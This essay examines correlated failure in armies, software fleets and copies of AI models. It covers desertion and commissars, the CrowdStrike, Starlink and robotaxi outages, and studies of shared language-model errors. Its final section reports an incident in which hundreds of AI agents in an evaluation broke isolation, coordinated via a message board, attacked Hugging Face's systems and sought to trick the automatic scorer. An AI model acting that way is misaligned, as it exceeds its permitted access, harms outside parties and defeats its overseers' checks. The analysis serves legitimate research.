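Fear played a smaller part in the Union army. The army caught only about 40% of deserters and hardly ever executed them. It also paid its soldiers little, and often late, yet fewer than 10% of them deserted. In *Cowards and Heroes*, Costa and Kahn (2003) studied the records of men in 303 companies to find out why.

Companies had about a hundred men each, and most included groups who had known each other at home. For each soldier, Costa and Kahn recorded how long he served before deserting, going absent without leave or getting arrested. They measured how mixed his company was as the chance that two of its men picked at random differed in, for example, occupation. A company divided equally between farmers and labourers would score 0.5, and one divided equally among four trades would score 0.75.

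Soldiers were less likely to desert or get into trouble if the men in their company were more alike in ethnicity, occupation and age. These similarities mattered more than ideology or morale. The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war* reports that group loyalty mattered twice as much as ideology in preventing desertion. Costa and Kahn had to infer a man's ideology from facts such as when he enlisted and how his county voted, which may make ideology look less important than it was. Men also had some choice of company, and those who joined up with their neighbours may have been more committed from the start.

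The study estimates each man's risk, so it doesn't show whether companies held or broke as a whole. Confederate evidence suggests that similarity can hold a company together or help break it up. McLauchlin (2015) describes Peter Bearman's finding that North Carolina soldiers in companies of similar men deserted less than others early in the war but more by the end. In 1865, neighbours who had enlisted together in 1861 often deserted as a group.

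In a hypothetical example, a company of neighbours loses 2% of its men to desertion in a good year and 18% in a bad one, while a mixed company loses 8% and 12%. If good and bad years are equally common, both companies lose 10% on average. The earlier formula gives a correlation between two soldiers' desertions of about 0.07 among the neighbours and 0.004 in the mixed company. A general who judged them in a good year would trust the neighbours more, even though they lose more men than the mixed company in a bad year.

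Neighbours share grievances as well as friendships. *First in Flight*, by the sociologist Katherine Giuffre, estimates that 12,000 of the 120,000 North Carolinians in the Confederate army deserted. Most of the deserters were small farmers, who had long opposed the wealthy planters. McLauchlin adds that soldiers from the hills were especially likely to desert, perhaps because the hills were easier to hide in.

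Court records probably understate how often soldiers ran away together. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Desertion, Cowardice and Punishment* suggests that charges of cowardice were rare partly because men often ran as a unit, which counted as a rout rather than cowardice.

### The commissar beside the commander

In 1918 the Bolsheviks began attaching political commissars to their army's units, largely because many of its officers had served the Tsar. Under this system of dual command, both the commander and the commissar had to sign an order. The commander answered to his military superiors and the commissar to the party. The secret police watched both men through informers and reported through a third chain of command. Stalin restored dual command in July 1941 and ended it in October 1942, when commissars became the commanders' deputies for political affairs.

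Commissars also ran political lessons, newspapers and party meetings, which gave soldiers across the country the same account of why they were fighting. Soldiers who believed it had a shared reason to obey. Surveillance can keep soldiers obedient even if they don't believe it, because a man who thinks one of his comrades may be an informer won't ask the others whether they would refuse an order. Informers can therefore prevent a mutiny from spreading, but they also keep the soldiers' discontent hidden until something exposes it.

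The Chinese army still uses a form of dual leadership. In a brigade, the commander and the political commissar normally hold equal rank, and both sit on the party committee that makes major decisions. The commissar oversees political education and has considerable influence over discipline and promotions.

Adding a commissar can make a unit more likely to carry out an order if he can act in the commander's place, or less likely if he can only veto him. Suppose each man has a 10% chance of refusing and they decide separately. The unit then fails to act 1% of the time if either man can carry out the order alone, and 19% of the time if both must sign it.

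Commissars are not always trustworthy themselves. In October 2025 China's defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers for serious breaches of discipline and suspected crimes. One was Admiral Miao Hua, who had run the armed forces' Political Work Department. The others included his deputy and the political commissars of the army and the navy. Because Miao's department vetted officers for promotion, any favouritism there could have given every service the same weakness. Commanders came under suspicion too. In January 2026 the ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general. Neither announcement shows that any unit would have disobeyed, and the charges may partly reflect rivalries among the leaders.

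### What fear did to Soviet divisions

In an early draft of their study, Lyall and Zhukov (2023) cite an estimate that nearly a third of all armies in conventional wars since 1800 have used blocking detachments to threaten their own troops. The published version, *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (2025), tests how this threat affects soldiers' behavior.

Lyall and Zhukov's main evidence covers 1,048 Soviet divisions from June 1941 to May 1945. They used service histories to work out how many officers of the secret police (the NKVD) and military counterintelligence each division had each month. The average was ten, or about one for every 1,376 soldiers, but one division had 243. These officers could detain and punish deserters without a trial, and some commanded blocking companies of about a hundred men. Lyall and Zhukov left out political officers who gave ideological training, so the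 study tests coercion, not indoctrination.

They then compared the number of officers with what happened to the soldiers, allowing for the soldiers' backgrounds and for constant differences between divisions, battles and months. The table shows the changes associated with doubling the number of officers.

| Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Missing in action | −1.4 |
| Taken prisoner | −0.2 |
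| Deserted | −0.06 |
| Killed | +0.52 |
| Received a medal for valour | −0.34 |

Lyall and Zhukov conclude that for every two soldiers the secret police may have kept from fleeing, three stayed and died. This ratio looks wrong because they multiply the change in missing soldiers by the average number missing, and the change in deaths by the average number killed. Both changes are shares of a division's total monthly losses, so both should be multiplied by that total. The fall in missing soldiers is then more than two and a half times the rise in deaths.

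The direction of the results is easier to trust. The NKVD sent more officers to divisions where it expected more men to flee, which would tend to hide any deterrent effect. Some soldiers recorded as missing had died or been captured by the Germans, but the number of recorded prisoners also fell, so officers were probably not just reclassifying men in their reports.

Lyall and Zhukov argue that fear makes soldiers with different levels of commitment behave more uniformly. Reluctant soldiers stay because running away has become more dangerous, while eager ones stop doing more than their orders require, in case their superiors punish them for that too. The fall in missing men and medals fits this argument, but both figures are averages, so they don't directly show that soldiers became more alike.

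A comparison of two divisions near Leningrad in autumn 1941 shows how the threat worked. The 168th Division had 57 secret-police officers and the 90th had one, though the divisions were similar in size and equipment and belonged to the same army. Road checkpoints turned the 168th's stragglers back to the front, and its general ordered repeated counterattacks, some without artillery support. In the 90th, soldiers put on civilian clothes and slipped away, and by 10 October its commander reported only 600 men available for duty.

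In that month's records, 4% of the 168th's losses were prisoners and 34% were dead, compared with 20% and 19% for the 90th. The share missing was almost the same in both. Fear may explain the difference, but so may the loss of leadership. The 90th lost three commanders in battle within three months, and a division without steady leadership may collapse however many police it has.

Lyall and Zhukov also looked at 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer men missing but more killed and wounded, and suffered more losses for each loss they inflicted. The detachments had no clear effect on the number taken prisoner. Countries that used them won 28% of their wars and lost 42%, while the rest won 37% and lost 30%. Lyall and Zhukov do not claim that the detachments caused these defeats, since an army that is already losing may turn to them in desperation.

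### Arrests before the war

Soldiers could also bring fear from home. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, asked whether Stalin's prewar arrests affected how men later fought. They linked the records of more than 11 million soldiers from Soviet Russia to the number of arrests within 10 kilometres of each man's birthplace.

Their theory can be written as a short formula. Let w be the effort a soldier would make if nobody threatened him, A the effort his commander orders, and r the repression he has seen. Repression alienates him by an amount α and frightens him by an amount δ. If he is inclined to do less than he is told, his actual effort is

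a = (w + r(δA − α)) / (1 + δr)

Repression reduces a four-unit difference in effort between two reluctant soldiers to 4/(1 + δr). If r, δ and α are 1 and A is 10, men who would have made efforts of 2 and 6 without repression make efforts of 5.5 and 7.5, which halves the gap. A keen soldier who would have made an effort of 14 makes one of 13, because he likes the state less and has no reason to fear punishment.

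The records mostly fit this account. Rozenas and colleagues compared men from nearby places and estimated the effect of having 32 arrests near a man's birthplace rather than none. The chance of being killed or wounded rose by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of about 21%, and the chance of a medal for valour fell by 0.7 points. A second method, which used sudden changes in the number of arrests at regional borders, gave larger effects: a rise of 6.3 points and a fall of 3.1. The evidence that repression reduced flight was weaker.

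Unlike Lyall and Zhukov, Rozenas and colleagues also tested directly for uniformity. They built an index of each unit's resolve from what happened to its soldiers and how those outcomes correlated with gaining ground. Resolve varied less among units whose men had seen more repression, with the least resolute units scoring higher, and the most resolute lower, than their counterparts among units whose men had seen less. The difference was modest, and the researchers can't rule out that commanders treated men from more repressed places differently, for instance by giving them more dangerous work.

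Neither fear nor belief makes divisions fail together if it stays constant. Roger Reese found that soldiers fought for a great variety of reasons, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*. But one secret police force may be keeping many reluctant men in line, which is a danger to the ruler. If that force collapsed, everyone who stayed mainly out of fear would lose their reason to stay at the same time.

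### When belief or fear loses its hold

Something close to this happened in the western Soviet Union in the summer of 1941. As German forces broke through, many soldiers from the recently annexed borderlands went home. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes others deserting in Ukraine, including a group of two hundred. Millions became prisoners, though many were surrounded and had little choice. Stalin's government responded with more fear. An order of August 1941 allowed the arrest of deserters' families, and one in July 1942 required penal units and more blocking units. By then the state had recovered enough to carry out its threats.

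East Germany's rulers had police, informers and political officers throughout their forces in October 1989. The forces still obeyed early that month, when police beat demonstrators in Berlin and Dresden. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen had already stayed away or objected to acting against the crowd. That afternoon three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other citizens in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city centre. The acting local party leader telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and let the march pass.

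Nobody ordered the forces in Leipzig to shoot, so we can't say how many would have refused. Party officials, whose job was to keep everyone else convinced, were the first to waver in public, and every policeman within range of a loudspeaker heard them at the same moment. Commissars and party secretaries can spread doubt through a force as efficiently as doctrine, because soldiers assume these officials know what the leadership wants.

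The Soviet forces faced a similar test in August 1991. On 18 August, hardliners including the defence minister and the head of the KGB detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Most units obeyed the order to enter the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, and a few tank crews under Major Sergei Evdokimov moved to protect him. Other commanders delayed, contacted both sides, and waited to see what their colleagues would do. The KGB's Alpha group was supposed to storm the building but declined. The defence minister began withdrawing the troops on 21 August, after three young men had died in the streets.

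Officers later had a strong reason to exaggerate their resistance, since Yeltsin had won. But Alpha's reluctance stemmed from January, when the group helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Soviet forces killed more than a dozen civilians, one of Alpha's officers died, and the leaders in Moscow then denied responsibility. The men's training had not changed by August, but they no longer trusted their leaders to take responsibility for an order to kill.

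## What happens when every machine in a fleet runs the same software?

Machines in a fleet can act alike without a shared belief or fear, because they usually depend on the same things. They all run the same program, so any flaw in it is in every unit, though only units that meet the triggering conditions will fail. An update can add a new flaw to all of them within minutes. Many machines also need a network to receive orders or send requests for help.

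Others need a positioning signal. In July 2019 a fault in ground equipment stopped Europe's Galileo satellites from providing reliable positions for about a week. Most receivers could also use the American GPS, so few people noticed, but a vehicle that relied on Galileo alone could not have determined its position reliably anywhere in the world. Likewise, if a map still shows a bridge that has collapsed, every vehicle using that map may plan a route across it.

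A whole fleet can also meet a situation its designers did not foresee, even if no machine has a broken part. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities. Accidents are enough to show how these shared parts work, but attackers can also exploit any of them.

### One faulty file

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an error there can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file disabled about 8.5 million machines, including computers at hospitals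 and airlines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* attributes that figure to Microsoft, which put it at under 1% of all Windows machines. Among Windows machines running Falcon, the share disabled must have been far higher.

The flaw was nearly five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that version 7.11 of the program, released in February, introduced a new type of rule with 21 defined inputs, but the program supplied only 20. In the tests and the first four rules, the 21st input was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked for it. One of the July rules required that input, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

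Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were switched off or offline during the 78 minutes and those running a version of Falcon older than 7.11. Each lacked either the flaw or the file that triggered it.

Withdrawing the file did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Many kept restarting, and technicians had to repair large numbers of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows machines running Falcon were back online after almost six days, and about 99% after almost eleven.

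### Drones without a video feed

Ukraine's forces use thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to communicate on the battlefield and operate some of their drones. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed at about 10:20 p.m. Ukrainian time and stayed down for about two and a half hours. The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* reports that by 10:41 Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, had written that it was down "across the entire front". In NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (2025), a SpaceX vice president blames software services that run the core of the network, so even terminals in working order lost their connection.

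Tens of thousands of users lost service, according to press reports, a small part of Starlink's millions of customers. But if Brovdi was right, nearly every Ukrainian unit that relied on Starlink lost its connection.

Some drones kept flying during the Starlink outage. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) quotes Brovdi as saying that units carried out combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Other units delayed their missions, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). The crews could improvise, and at least some of their drones evidently didn't need Starlink to fly. A drone that chooses its own targets would depend less on a network and more on its program.

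### Taxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

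The failure took hours to develop. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that some traffic lights were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them until about 5 p.m. The cars then began sending remote workers far more requests for confirmation than usual. The workers fell behind, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

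According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for the company's whole fleet. Suppose each request takes half a minute (an invented figure), so the 70 workers can answer 140 requests a minute. Few cars wait long if 130 requests arrive each minute, but if 160 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request waits almost three minutes. The Afghan garrisons that relied on a few helicopters had a similar problem.

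CBS News gives another explanation, that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off from their base. Waymo's filing mentions only the surge in requests.

Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area, about a third of its fleet of more than 2,500. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they seemed to need outside help, though some were ordinary traffic delays. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also says that over 1,500 cars stalled, but it apparently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo's cars in Los Angeles and Phoenix ran the same software but did not face a blackout.

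Even so, a few dozen stranded cars caused serious trouble. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and two others that got in the way of fire crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

Stopping when in doubt is a sensible rule for one car, but if many cars stop at once, they can block a city's streets. If a security force's machines followed the same rule and stopped together, the ruler could not use them, and a crowd facing them would be safer.

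### Wuhan, and fleets that people switch off

A larger robotaxi failure occurred in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. More than 100 cars run by the internet company Baidu stopped in the road because of a "system malfunction", according to the police statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The newspaper reports that Baidu had hundreds of cars in the city, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000. Perhaps a tenth of the fleet failed by Singh's figure, and a larger share by the newspaper's.

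iFeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's central computers. This is plausible but unconfirmed. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not published the cause by September. Without knowing the cause, we can't tell why the other cars kept going.

Baidu suspended its robotaxi service across the city the next day. Service began to return in August, but only in the suburbs. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months.

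In November 2026, California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after incidents at construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere in the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). When a few cars make a dangerous mistake, their owner has reason to think the rest would make it too and may have to stop them all, whereas a police chief doesn't send every officer home because a few have crashed their patrol cars.

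### Patriot batteries and the crews who trusted them

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the machines kept working but attacked the wrong targets. A Patriot battery uses radar to find aircraft and incoming missiles, and fires missiles to destroy them. During the invasion of Iraq that March, one shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. SpaceNews reports that two days later another locked on to a US F-16. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

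The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later investigated. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that US crews were using a largely automatic mode suited to heavy missile attacks, and that the army had trained them to trust the software. That training made the crews less likely to catch the software's mistakes, which was their job. An inquiry into the Navy jet incident, which the AI Incident Database lists, found fault with operators at two batteries, so having a second crew did not prevent the mistake. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Scharre's paper on autonomous weapons, attributes the accidents to both human and machine failures.

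These failures were days apart and involved only a few of the 62 American and allied batteries. The rest kept operating without such an accident, probably because few friendly aircraft crossed their radar in a way that the software mistook for a missile. So every unit can carry the same flaw without all of them failing on the same day. But Patriots fired so rarely that two mistakes made up 18% of engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

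Commanders then barred all crews from the fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable identification signal, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16*. They could do this quickly because each battery still had people who could take over the decision to fire.

### Updating a few machines first

A staged update goes to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Staging lowers β, the shared part of each machine's risk.

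Suppose a fleet has 1,000 machines, and each update has a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw that stops every machine it reaches. Each machine also has a 0.5% chance of failing independently. If the operator updates all the machines together, about half of each machine's risk is shared (β ≈ 0.5). If the operator instead updates ten machines first and catches nine out of ten such flaws before updating the rest, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls to 0.05%, and β falls to about 0.09.

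Before the July crashes, CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but it sent rule files to everyone at once. It has since begun staging those too. Sending the July file to a small group first would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because the file crashed machines soon after it arrived.

Staging helps much less with flaws that stay hidden. Version 7.11 went through a staged release with its missing input, and nothing happened for months. A trial on a few Patriot batteries might have found nothing wrong if no friendly aircraft had flown past at the wrong angle. A staged release might also miss errors of judgment that an AI model makes only in rare situations. An army may also be unable to wait, because if the enemy learns to jam its drones, each one stays vulnerable until it gets the new software.

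### Running more than one version

An operator can also run different programs on different machines. If half of the 1,000 machines run one program and half run another, a flaw in either stops only 500. But either program could have such a flaw, so the chance of losing at least half the fleet roughly doubles. Similarly, a ruler who divides his army between rival generals is less likely to lose all of it at once but more likely to lose part of it.

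Keeping some machines on an older version of the same program is cheaper, but it protects only against recently introduced mistakes. By July 2024, version 7.11 was old enough that even customers who stayed two versions behind were probably running a release with the same flaw.

Separately written programs can still share errors if their programmers work from the same specification, as Knight and Leveson's students did. CrowdStrike had a separate program for checking new rule files, but it relied on the same definition as the rules. It therefore checked the files as if the rules would receive 21 inputs, and approved the faulty file.

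The government may even set the specification. An industry source cited by FintecDaily says that local rules require driverless cars in San Francisco to stop when they cannot proceed safely. If so, cars from rival companies might all stop in the next blackout, even if their software differs. A draft Chinese standard described by iFeng would instead require cars to handle problems on their own when they lose contact with remote staff. This would remove one shared dependency but make each car rely more on its own software.

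### Missing pay and missing signals

An army that gets all its pay from one treasury has the same kind of weakness as a fleet that gets all its orders through one network. Afghan outposts that relied on American aircraft had it too. Adding outposts or terminals would not have removed the weakness, because the new ones would have depended on the same aircraft or network.

People usually take longer to fail when such support disappears. Many Afghan police stayed at their posts for months without pay or much American air support, and each man could decide how long to stay. Machines that follow the same rule for a lost signal may all stop within minutes. The cars in San Francisco kept going longer because they could cross most dark intersections without help, and remote workers kept up with their requests for several hours.

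Machines and soldiers also recover differently. When Starlink came back, the terminals worked as before. A soldier who deserted because he wasn't paid may not return when he gets his back pay, especially if he now expects the government to lose. But machines don't always recover as soon as the shared fault is gone. After CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, many of the computers it had crashed still had to be repaired by hand.

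A software-driven force could also depend on paid workers. Waymo's cars needed remote workers to answer them, and the crashed Windows machines needed technicians to fix them. If a ruler stopped paying such workers, or they refused to work, many of his machines might soon stop too.

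## Do copies of one AI model make the same decisions?

Driverless cars that run the same program will normally do the same thing in the same situation. Language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, are less predictable. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. So if two copies of a model read the same order, one may write "comply" and the other "refuse".

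Copies also rarely read exactly the same thing. A model's output depends on its context, which includes its instructions, any messages it has received and its own earlier notes. Two copies that start a patrol with identical orders will soon have different contexts if they go down different streets.

Copies of one model have the same probability of each act in a given context. Suppose 1,000 machines run the same model, which refuses to fire 30% of the time in a certain situation. About 300 will refuse, and 19 times out of 20 the number will fall between about 272 and 328. In that situation the machines decide independently, even though they are identical. Their failures are correlated only to the extent that this probability varies between situations, as in the shared-rate formula for battalions.

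Operators can also reduce the randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. If the decision to fire rests on a single token, a model that gives firing a 51 percent probability will fire every time at that setting.

### Why thirty copies can be worth one

Researchers have mostly studied mistakes, because questions with known answers are easy to mark. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models, in teams of 2 to 30 copies, 529 Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of things like how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They collected about 2.5 million answers before any copy had seen another's.

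They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. They then split each error into three parts:

e = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the extra error it makes every time on this question, and u is the part of the error that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging many answers can cancel only u.

In the median model, c accounted for 90.6% of the variation in errors. Two copies' errors on the same question therefore correlate at 0.906 across questions, and thirty copies are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent ones. The average of thirty answers had only 1.7% less error than a single answer. It would have had 74% to 79% less if the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth.

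Yet once the effect of the question was removed, the remaining errors of two teammates had almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.03). The copies went wrong together because the same questions misled all of them, much as some inputs were hard for all of Eckhardt and Lee's programmers. Raising the temperature made the answers more than four times as scattered, but it changed the error of a team of ten by only about 1%.

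Different models also made similar mistakes. Their errors correlated at 0.591, so even thirty different models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this bias explained only about a sixth of the question-specific error. Errors in the answer key also explained little of it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and not the most advanced ones. The models answered without extended reasoning. The correlation also depends on the questions, falling to about 0.76 on a small set about counting objects in containers. More importantly, it describes copies that all face the same question. If a thousand machines face a thousand different questions, they share only the model's general bias. They are most likely to go wrong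 together when they all face the same question, such as when a ruler gives them all the same order.

A commander who polls many copies may also become too confident. Bara had one model read the same documents repeatedly and found that its errors correlated at 0.719. He then calculated a range for the true value by combining the readings as if they were independent. The range contained the true value 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings from the same source, because it had become much too narrow.

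### Three observers who miss the same thing

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested newer models with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In this version, each player secretly follows one of two conventions for interpreting hints. Copies of a model read the record of a game's opening rounds and had to work out which convention each player was using. The test covered 250 games and five models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and four versions of Claude).

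Each player had three observers. When the observers were copies of GPT-5.4-mini, all three were wrong about a player 3.5 times as often as if their errors had been independent. For the Claude models, this ratio ranged from 4.7 to 18.6 and was highest for Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate of them. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong about a player 16% of the time, compared with the less than 1% expected from independent errors.

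As with the battalions, the average failure rate can hide shared failures. A better model may make fewer occasional mistakes but still repeat the ones it makes every time. Among players the record contained evidence about, a single observer was wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Opus 5.5. The chance that all three observers were wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread such a player, three others misread the same player 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

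Longer reasoning didn't help. Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer at its highest setting, but it was no more accurate about these players, and its copies were about as alike as before. Mixing different Claude models helped slightly. In teams of three different models, all three were wrong 7.5% of the time, although those models were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5.

This evidence comes from one card game with only two possible answers, and all the copies read the same record, so a misleading record could fool any careful reader. A statistical model based only on how hard each player was to read and how accurate each AI model was predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. People show a milder version of the same pattern.

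### Buying models from different companies

An army could try to avoid shared mistakes by buying its models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how different such models are. It compares the answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models on another, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

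When two models were both wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on more of their wrong answers, even when they had different makers and designs. With accuracy held constant, coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to the agreement on Helm. It added about seven on Hugging Face, where Kim and colleagues could also control for features such as shared design. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

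Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% would have got none.

Random choice is a low standard for comparison, however, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and measured how alike two models were by how well a compression program could shrink samples of their writing together. The least similar pairs shared fewer wrong answers than the most similar pairs, but still more than chance. They scored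 0.09, compared with 0.17 for the most similar pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The study compared only pairs and did not test whether a team of dissimilar models would do better.

Relying on earlier work, including that of Kim and colleagues, Tieman and Markou warn that models from different makers can still fail in the same ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some reasons: companies train their models on much of the same public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that the errors of models in the same family were not clearly more alike than those of unrelated models.

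Better models may not always share more failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scored how often programs written by different models failed on the same inputs, with 0 meaning no more often than if they failed independently. The highest-scoring pair, at 2.40, was two weaker models from different companies, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The lowest-scoring pair was at 0.80, and the paper concludes that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways. Kim and colleagues measured identical wrong answers rather than failures on the same input, so the two findings could both be right. An army would have to test the particular models it planned to combine.

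### Seven hundred agents out of how many?

None of these experiments involved ordering a model to do something it should refuse, or giving it a reason to disobey. The closest large-scale case is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps on their own) could exploit software flaws, and some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face's real systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did.

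OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 used the resulting message board. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, which OpenAI describes as a research prototype it did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

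The share that took part depends on which agents we count. The 700 participants were about 58% of the agents that used the board, but at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched. On the afternoon of 11 July, they were the vast majority of agents active on the board. All three figures are compatible with agents having the same probability of taking part when in the same context, and with that probability varying greatly between contexts. An agent with an ordinary task and no messages rarely got involved, while an agent reading hundreds of messages about the attack usually did.

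Many of the agents also had the same problem, a task that was probably impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way, and METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to their own tasks, or access to shared passwords and computing resources.

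At least one agent stayed out of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a passage from METR's account in which an agent's reasoning describes the activity as malicious and concludes that the agent should avoid it. The refusal did not stop the attack, just as one policeman's refusal at Józefów could not stop the massacre.

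METR's evidence has serious gaps. The investigators could not run the main model. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and some LessWrong commenters argue that nobody should call such an inquiry independent. The analysis also covers only agents that used the message board, so we can't compare them with similar agents that never found it.

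### When copies read each other's messages

Behavior can spread between AI agents through messages, because a message that an agent reads becomes part of its context and can change the probability of everything it does next. According to Greenblatt, once one agent had found a way to get at Hugging Face's data, hundreds of others were using it within hours. They could hardly have acted so quickly if each had needed to find the method for itself.

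The transcripts include the agents' written reasoning, so METR could sometimes distinguish copying from a shared tendency to have the same idea. Historians of the French mutinies have no such record of what each regiment was thinking. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, probably because the two agents were similar and faced the same crowded board. A later agent copied the idea after looking at an existing mailbox, and noted in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention.

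Some agents followed a leader. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with that agent. A researcher told METR that the agents' training included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. Some agents may have joined because they took another agent's request as an instruction.

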